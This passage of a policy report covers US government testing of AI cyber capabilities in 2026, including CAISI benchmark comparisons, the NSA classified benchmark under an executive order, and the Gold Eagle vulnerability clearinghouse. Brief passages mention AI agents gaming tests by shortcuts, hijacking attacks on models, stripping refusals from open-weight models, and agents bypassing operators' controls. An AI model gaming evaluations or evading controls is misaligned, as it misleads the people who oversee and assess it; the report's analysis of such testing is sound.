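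CAISI later reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in December 2025, on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 (CAISI, 2026), and on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table compares cyber scores from these reports. The DeepSeek V3.1 figures also come from the December report.

| Chinese model | Exercise | Score | Best American score in the comparison |
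|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CVE-Bench | 36.7% | 66.7% (Opus 4) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | 66.7% (Opus 4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32%, estimated from some of the tasks | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |

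Cybench and CTF-Archive-Diamond consist of puzzles from hacking contests, in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. CVE-Bench uses publicly catalogued flaws in real software. In ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It must build the most powerful attack it can.

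The ranking of the American models changes from one exercise to the next. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the contest puzzles (70.5% to 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%). A ranking of models by "cyber capability" therefore depends a good deal on which exercises it includes.

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path. The institutes estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the path. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole path in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

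The institutes concluded that Kimi K3, once told to attack and given network access, could attack small, weakly defended business networks without further human help. They called the results preliminary, partly because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements meant they could run only some tests.

### What a cyber score measures

A cyber score is the share of a set of exercises, or parts of exercises, that a model completed under particular conditions. The score can change with conditions such as the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of computing the model was allowed.

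Partial credit can make a model's score look more alarming than its performance. ExploitBench awards points for 16 kinds of progress, from crashing the browser engine to running the attacker's own code, which is the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never achieved that outcome in 41 tasks, so its score does not mean that it could break into Chrome one time in three. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

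The network exercise has a similar problem because its steps require unequal amounts of work. TechInformed pointed out that the later steps take longer and need more specialized knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 of 32 has therefore probably done less than half the work of the attack.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of finishing the attack within seven tries. But by the standard calculation, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

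A model's tools and prompts also affect its test results. CAISI's agents work inside a software framework that lets them run commands and see the output, and a better framework might improve the same model's performance. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a custom prompt from its developer. Prompts could plausibly affect cyber tests too.

CAISI caps how long a model can work, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and the other models one million tokens, weighted by type. The limit on The Last Ones was 100 million tokens. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could use more tokens, so a failure within the limit doesn't prove that the model can't do the task.

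GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report on that model and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 later the same month. The two institutes did not explain the change. It is small beside the gap to Mythos Preview but larger than the 0.9-point margin CAISI gave for the first score, which suggests that the margin does not account for some differences in how testers run the benchmark.

CAISI also combines results from many benchmarks into one figure for each model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

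$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about six times in ten.

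From these figures, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. However, cyber was only one of five equally weighted subjects in that estimate, and the model's cyber result came from a single benchmark. CAISI gave a separate cyber estimate for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of about four months.

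None of these scores measures real-world risk. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal. In ExploitBench, the testers show the model the flaw, so it doesn't have to find it. A model might do well on both and still fail against a company that monitors its network. The exercises can also understate the risk, because a real attacker can combine a model with human skill and stolen passwords, and can spend months on an attack.

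The danger also depends on who can use the ability. A very capable model whose developer screens every request may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download. GLM-5.2, for example, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused on ten exploit-building tasks that gave no malicious purpose. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can also remove its refusals altogether.

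A model can also get a high score by cheating. CAISI has published research on how AI agents try to game standardized tests. If a model finds the answer through a shortcut, the result is not evidence that it can hack.

To estimate harm from a test score, officials would need to know who is likely to use the model, what those people could already do without it, and how well defended their targets are. The published reports contain little of this information. They are good evidence of which of two models is better at an exercise, but much weaker for predicting how many break-ins will follow a release.

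### Objections to the comparisons with Chinese models

The most obvious reason to suspect bias in CAISI's findings on DeepSeek is political. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI works for him, and one of its jobs is to support the adoption of American AI abroad, so it has an interest in finding that foreign models are worse.

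CAISI's later reports include results favorable to Chinese models, which makes it harder to believe that the center simply produces the conclusions Lutnick would like. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and listed this among its main findings. In July it reported that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks had ever worked on GLM-5.2. With attacks that CAISI's software developed by trial and error, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the American closed ones.

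The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them by their results. It also used two sets of tasks that developers could not easily have trained on.

That answer is fairly good, and DeepSeek had at least as much reason to choose tests that favored its own model. But neither of the held-back sets was about cyber, and CAISI describes CTF-Archive-Diamond as public. Choosing the tests in advance also does not show that they are the right ones. V4 Pro came close to the American models on mathematics and natural science, and sometimes matched or beat them, so a set with less programming and hacking would have produced a smaller gap.

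The strongest objection to CAISI's safeguard tests is that it ran the Chinese and American models differently. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models in that report to its own servers, so the tests left out any protections in the Chinese companies' own online services. It tested the American models with all their public protections switched on, including the outer screening software. CAISI acknowledged that testing the Chinese models through those companies' services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

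This seems fair for a business that downloads the model and so gets exactly what CAISI tested, but it is a less fair description of using the developer's own app. Capability scores are less affected because CAISI switched off the American models' outer screening for those tests and checked its setup by reproducing some of the Chinese developers' published results.

### Buying, shared test sites and chemistry

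CAISI has also started working on tests that other parts of government can use. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA). NIST said the agreement would support evaluation at the purchasing stage for USAi, GSA's service for giving federal agencies access to AI models. Officials could then see test results before the government buys or adopts a model, when it is still easy to choose a different one. In its short description of the agreement, NIST does not say whether a poor result would exclude a model.

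The same month, Edwards reported, CAISI made a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to test AI systems while keeping data confidential. This could help because a useful test needs both the developer's model and the agency's secret questions, and neither side wants to hand over its part.

Another NIST division launched a testing platform called the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described it as an isolated site where researchers can test models on data the models have not seen. Organizations can contribute a private dataset and a task, or submit a model for testing. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard listing each model by name, with its scores and their uncertainty.

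Participation in the platform is voluntary. It opened with only three tests and results from one model, and the first tasks involve analyzing images, not cyber. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks and make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data. An agency could then test models on its own material without giving it to the developers. The public leaderboard would also differ considerably from CAISI's confidential reports.

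The October 2026 chemistry benchmark, DualChem, came from a partnership between CAISI and Scale AI that began in February 2025. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

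Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered around half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale, which produced these figures, sells testing services to governments and companies. It told FedScoop that it could build similar tests for any other subject officials care about.

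The government chose chemistry as the first subject, and Scale kept the questions private so developers could not train models on them. The arrangement gives the center a test that its small staff might have struggled to build. It also means that a company with products to sell designed the test and produced the first results. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said analyzing the results and deciding what to do about them had to remain the government's job.

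## The NSA's classified benchmark and voluntary early access to models

NSA lends specialists to CAISI's tests and, since the summer of 2026, has also had its own testing process. Under the June 2026 order, NSA uses a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can hack, and its director sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then choose to give the government early access to it.

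### Why Trump signed the order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company held back a general release and gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. About 150 organizations received it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). OpenAI soon offered a comparable model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to its own selected group.

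Federal agencies then had to ask private companies for access to some of the best hacking tools. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about Mythos. Gold reported that by early May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Technology companies and other White House officials objected.

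Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May at a ceremony with the heads of leading AI companies. He called off the signing that day, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He signed a revised order in private on 2 June.

The CSIS analysts compared the signed order with a leaked draft and found them largely similar. Both made sharing models voluntary. The main change was to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called this a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible for a company that needs a month to prepare a release anyway, but one that wanted to release sooner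 would still have to wait or give the government less time.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order covers the testing and release of frontier models. It gave three agencies 60 days to set up the process and named several officials they had to consult.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the Commerce Department, through NIST |
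| Set the threshold for a covered frontier model | The Director of NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA, and other Defense Department officials as appropriate |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with AI developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |

Commerce, the department with the most experience of testing unreleased models, has only a consulting role, and the order does not name it among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold. Trump also gave the Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles, only a consulting role, which she exercises through the National Cyber Director, and left her off the list for the threshold. The CSIS analysts nevertheless thought that including her put political judgment ahead of technical expertise.

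The executive order's wording leaves some doubt about who decides whether a given model is covered. After telling the agencies to determine the threshold, Trump assigned "such a determination" to the Director of NSA. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold, but the order doesn't name who compares each model with it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean that the director also decides which models are covered. That is probably how the process works, since NSA helps run the benchmark.

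The order does not publicly define "advanced cyber capabilities". A White House official later said the tests check, among other things, whether a model can find vulnerabilities and penetrate outside networks, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*.

The voluntary framework lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are still developing would count as covered;
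- give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against leaks by insiders;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, the outside organizations that will get the model early.

Section 3 ends with a clause denying agencies any new power to require licenses. In a post quoted by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" creating a licensing regime. That overstates the clause, since agencies keep the powers they already have.

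### Thirty days before which release

Under the order, the government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Many reports misdescribed this as 30 days before public release. Breaking Defense wrote that access came before "publication". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described it as access before release, without explaining that the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners. Roll Call described the timing correctly, as did the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

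The difference matters because, under the order, the government would get the model first, then the partners, and later the public. The word "other" suggests that Trump also thought of the government as a trusted partner.

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could give the government three days and still comply with the order. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published Rosen and O'Brien's collection of comments, wanted a longer period. He warned that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

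The period also depends on the developer planning a partner release. If a company plans to release a model directly to the public, the order doesn't specify which date to count back from.

### How an imaginary model would go through the process

Suppose a developer called Alder is training a model it expects to be very good at finding software flaws. It plans to release the model to partners on 3 March 2027 and to the public on 14 April. The steps in the table follow the order, but the dates are invented.

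| Date | What happens | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Alder asks whether its unfinished model would be covered | Alder doesn't have to ask, and the government has no deadline for answering |
| 25 January | NSA decides that the model passes the threshold | Officials share the assessment only "as appropriate"; they need not give reasons, and Alder has no right of appeal |
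| 1 February | Alder gives the government access | Alder may refuse, or offer fewer than 30 days |
| February | Alder and the government choose partners, such as a bank and a power company | The order contains no criteria for choosing them and no way to settle a disagreement |
| 3 March | The partners get the model | Alder has no duty to fix problems that the government found |
| 14 April | Alder releases the model to the public | The order sets no minimum gap after the partner release and requires no approval |

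The government gets the model 72 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, government access would start on 15 March, twelve days after the partners got the model.

If the NSA takes until 20 February to answer Alder's question, Alder could postpone the partner release, give the government access before getting an answer, or keep to its schedule and give the government about eleven days of early access. None of these choices would breach the order.

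Or suppose government testers discover on 2 March that the model can break into bank networks without human help. They can ask Alder to wait, but the order doesn't allow them to extend the deadline or require Alder to comply. If Alder ignores them, the order sets no penalty for that either, and officials would have to look for authority to act under another law.

The framework that the agencies wrote later may fill some of these gaps. To fill such gaps, De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposed a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model by default. An official who wanted a longer restriction would have to cite a specific legal power and explain the decision in writing, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. She argued that the two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer had shown the need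 for such rules, because outsiders could not tell when the review period had started or what would justify extending it.

### From the order to a working process

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the framework. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline, but would not discuss the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. The official responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone.

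White House staff met companies the next day to go through the framework. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, presumably those of the final version. Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. The CSIS analysts had predicted in June that the order would change little for developers, because most of the major ones already had testing agreements with CAISI.

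NSA was still talking to developers about carrying out the order on 27 August, when its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), he named no companies and did not confirm whether any had given NSA an unreleased model, or whether the early access process was fully running. His goal was also wider than the order, under which developers offer early access only to models above the threshold. He seems to have been thinking partly of models that NSA could use in its own work.

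In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive". His statement, which CBS News reported in an article on the framework, is the clearest public sign that a developer has used the framework. But Altman then discussed working with the US and British safety institutes, so he may have been referring at least partly to CAISI's testing.

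The framework's text was still secret on 10 September. That week, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that officials had previewed the framework for selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Large developers could therefore plan releases around rules that small ones had to guess at. Neither the companies nor the government has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place.

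In October, NSA joined CISA and CAISSI, the renamed CAISI, in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices deal with AI agents that bypass their operators' controls, and do not explain how NSA decides that a model is covered. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that White House officials met six companies in December to set dates for implementing the White House Accord, a separate agreement.

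### Whether open-weight models are exempt

ExecutiveGov also reported that in August the White House told leading developers it would exclude open-weight models from the testing program. The order has no such exception. It refers to "AI models" in general and covers them based on their cyber capabilities, regardless of how developers distribute them.

The report may still be accurate, since officials could have put an exception in the unpublished framework, but there is little public evidence of one. Stan's account that open-source developers were missing from the August briefings is a different claim, because leaving a company out of a meeting doesn't exempt its models.

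An exemption would make practical sense if officials assumed that open-weight developers, especially Chinese ones, would not cooperate. But it would leave a serious gap, because testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a file that people have downloaded. The NSA could still download the model and run the benchmark once it was public, but by then an attacker could have it too.

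### Whether NSA should set a secret threshold

There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that publishing the benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Developers could also train their models on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores less meaningful.

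NSA also has expertise that few civilian agencies can match. Its staff both attack and defend networks, so they are well placed to judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target. Rosen welcomed combining classified benchmarks with closer industry cooperation as a step toward managing the risks more systematically.

The disagreement is mostly about how much else has to be secret. De Mooy pointed to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggested that it could do something similar for AI by publishing the kinds of capability, or the amount of computing power used in training, that would trigger a review. Developers would then know early whether to contact the government.

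A computing threshold would be a crude filter, as De Mooy acknowledged. An earlier federal rule used $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training. A company could stay just below such a threshold, or improve a finished model's hacking with extra training that used little computing power. But developers would need the threshold only to know when to expect a test, and the secret benchmark could then measure the model's hacking ability. This seems a reasonable compromise, and it answers the main argument for secrecy because the content of the tests would stay secret.

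In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that because NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposed that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security center, act as outside assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. It also proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money and already have secure facilities. However, they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which oversees NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the department.

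NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. In May 2026, its director, General Joshua Rudd, announced a task force to speed up the use of commercial AI models on the most highly classified military and intelligence networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The task force was to get its technical expertise mainly from NSA's AI Security Center, which Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned to run the classified cyber tests.

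This overlap probably gives NSA a reason to label too many models rather than to overlook a dangerous one, since each label is a chance to get a model early. It could also make NSA slower to warn others about an ability it hoped to use itself. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but because the benchmark is secret, there wouldn't be any even if it had.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that if a foreign developer submitted a model to an American signals intelligence agency, this could raise security concerns in the developer's home country. Hickok doubted that many foreign governments would trust NSA to certify AI systems for their own use.

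### Risks outside the benchmark

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Bearman wanted officials to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a model's ability to speed up AI research without human help.

That would be awkward for NSA, which is not an obvious choice to assess biological risks. CAISI already tests for chemical and biological risks under its own agreements, so the government has some way to examine a model that NSA passes over. But a bad result in CAISI's tests would not make the model a covered frontier model or trigger the order's partner process.

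Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the IAPS response, was concerned about models that a company never releases. Developers often use their most capable models internally for months, and might keep one in-house because it is too dangerous to sell. The order allows a developer to ask about any model under development, so an internal model could receive the label. But the access period is counted back from the model's release to partners, and a model kept in-house would have no such release. O'Brien wanted the benchmarking to cover powerful internal models whatever their developers planned to do with them.

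### What Congress can find out

Hickok's main complaint was that the order lacks accountability. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (which audits agencies for Congress), and offers the public no way to obtain the criteria or results. She contrasted this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and outsiders can eventually examine its decisions.

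The order leaves Congress able to question NSA in closed hearings or ask for an audit. The framework is unclassified, so officials would need a reason other than classification to refuse a request for it. But members of Congress who don't know which models NSA has tested will find it hard to ask useful questions about them. De Mooy suggested publishing yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, none of which would reveal the content of a test.

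The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on money agencies already have and does not settle what resources the benchmarking needs. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about many unreleased models in government systems would create an attractive target for attackers.

### Whether developers can really say no

A developer formally loses nothing by declining to take part, but two law firms saw possible disadvantages. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised clients that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners themselves. Ropes & Gray thought that if most large developers joined, customers and others might come to treat participation as the normal standard of care, and a company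 that refused could face informal pressure.

De Mooy went further, writing that in the weeks after the order, the review process depended on government pressure and on developers' belief that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Her main example was the export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer. The Congressional Research Service also suggested that Congress examine how this episode might affect companies' willingness to comply.

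The shutdown showed developers that the government could take a model off the market, and any company deciding whether to cooperate with NSA would remember that. The shutdown is weaker evidence about the framework itself, which was unfinished at the time. No developer is publicly known to have refused to give early access and suffered for it, but companies need not disclose whether they took part, so a refusal could easily stay secret.

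Free-market groups share some of this suspicion. In *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised Trump for rejecting an approval process but questioned how voluntary the new process would be, because he had left so much to the agencies' discretion. It also said Congress was missing from the process. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute with very different politics, also wanted Congress to act, by setting testing standards and making clear who was in charge.

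Others think developers can refuse the process too easily. The Congressional Research Service noted that the process would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order but told Roll Call that he would make reviews mandatory. A bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in September 2025 would have the Energy Department conduct the reviews instead of the NSA.

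## Sharing and fixing the software flaws that AI models find

A capable model can find previously unknown flaws in real software, sometimes in very large numbers. Finding a flaw makes people safer only after someone confirms that it is real, tells the software's maker, decides how urgent it is, writes a patch and gets users to install the patch. Until then, an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw.

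On 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that the companies in Project Glasswing, its early-access group for Mythos Preview, had found hundreds of critical or high-severity flaws in their own software and more than ten thousand flaws in total, according to Aspen Digital. Anthropic did not release the underlying data, so outsiders can't check these figures. Aspen Digital concluded that progress was now limited by how fast flaws could be confirmed, how much time software maintainers had, and how fast organizations could install patches, rather than by how fast flaws could be found.

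The shortage is worst in open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Volunteers often maintain this software, and some told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated bug reports were overwhelming them. They couldn't ignore the reports because some were startlingly accurate.

Forkast reported that submissions to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of known flaws, rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026 NIST moved entries from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category to concentrate on new ones. Forkast blamed AI, but the rise came before Mythos, so the newest models have probably worsened an existing backlog.

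### The clearinghouse

In section 2(d) of the June 2026 order, Trump gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA. The White House text gives it three tasks:

- coordinate scanning, so that participants don't all search the same software;
- find flaws and confirm that they are real;
- coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches, in order of priority.

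Suppose four companies run similar models on the same file-compression program and send its two volunteer maintainers 300 reports describing 40 different flaws. A working clearinghouse would have asked three of the companies to scan other software, merged the duplicate reports, thrown out the false alarms and told the maintainers which five flaws to fix first.

AI developers and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part. At a Senate hearing the day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. He called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change was to cut the deadline for creating the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*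 (2026). The CSIS comparison of the draft and the signed order had found that same cut in the length of the government's early access to models, so Bessent may have mixed up the two provisions.

The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. It may still have formed the clearinghouse on time, since a spokesperson said agencies had started work internally in June, according to CPO Magazine. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle used the government's existing powers and resources and had already begun to receive and rank reports. It did not say how many flaws the program had received, confirmed or fixed.

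Officials told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers would rank and repair the flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the officials declined to name the companies involved, though Anthropic had said it would participate.

Reports come in through VINCE, an existing vulnerability disclosure platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they prefer, according to the law firm Steptoe. Sharing this information is harder, because a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to share it without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

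In August, CISA described Gold Eagle more narrowly, as a software tool that checks AI-generated reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's disclosure standards then open cases in VINCE, which remains the agency's main tool, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. People with an ordinary report should keep using VINCE directly. Gold Eagle is a useful filter, but it covers only the first part of the job that Trump assigned to the clearinghouse.

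Gold Eagle also has competitors. The Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, runs a program called Akrites to help open-source developers find and handle flaws. The security company Chainguard has a similar program called Athena, with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. California announced its own AI cyber defense program in August. These programs could divide the work, but without coordination they could also duplicate it, which Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent.

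*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Their assessment seems right, because the clearinghouse can sort reports with software and some engineers but can't order the thousands of organizations involved to patch their systems.

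### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that tells the government about a flaw might worry that customers will sue, that a regulator will use the report against it, or that sharing information with competitors will lead to an antitrust case. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all three worries by protecting companies that follow its rules when they share descriptions of vulnerabilities or defensive measures, including fixes. It also protects the confidentiality of what they share, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains.

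Gold Eagle relies on these protections, which Congress has repeatedly let lapse or come close to lapsing. The act first lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, and in February extended it until 30 September. The Trump administration asked for ten more years. At the July launch, eleven weeks before the act was due to expire, a senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. It is unclear whether Congress renewed the act after 30 September.

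A lapse in the act doesn't make sharing illegal. Mondaq suggested that the terms for joining Gold Eagle could provide some protection without the act. A contract could keep a report confidential and limit how the agencies use it, but could not stop a customer or competitor who never signed the contract from suing. It would therefore be a poor substitute for the act's protection from lawsuits, which is probably the part company lawyers care about most.

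### CISA's own access to Mythos

The government can also look for flaws itself. CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced the model. A week later, the White House still had not set clear parameters for how CISA should use it, according to people cited in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

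In the June order, Trump had told CISA to help other agencies, state governments and operators such as rural hospitals get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA was therefore supposed to help others use such models before it had clear instructions for using one itself.

By July, both NSA and CISA were reportedly using Mythos to search government code and networks for weaknesses, according to CPO Magazine. CISA has an obvious reason to get any flaw it finds fixed, whereas NSA might prefer to keep a flaw in widely used software secret so it can break into foreign networks. The government has a process for settling this conflict, but designed it for flaws that people found one at a time.

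### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide together whether to tell a software maker about a flaw the government has discovered or keep it secret for spying, law enforcement or military use. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. The process grew out of a 2008 directive by President George W. Bush, and agencies adopted a written policy in 2010. The public learned the details only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for a copy and published the partly redacted text (EFF, 2015).

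Pressure for a more open process grew in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using a flaw stolen from NSA. ITPro Today's *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* recounts that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly criticized the government for stockpiling vulnerabilities. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it. The damage therefore came from slow patching, which no disclosure process can fix, as well as from NSA's secrecy.

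The White House published a new charter that November. It put ten departments and agencies on an Equities Review Board: Defense (including NSA and Cyber Command), Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, OMB and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The White House cybersecurity coordinator, then Rob Joyce, led the process. NSA serves as its executive secretariat, so it receives and circulates the submissions and keeps the records. This is convenient because NSA probably finds many of the flaws, but it gives control of the paperwork to the agency with perhaps the strongest interest in secrecy.

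A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter then sets out these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
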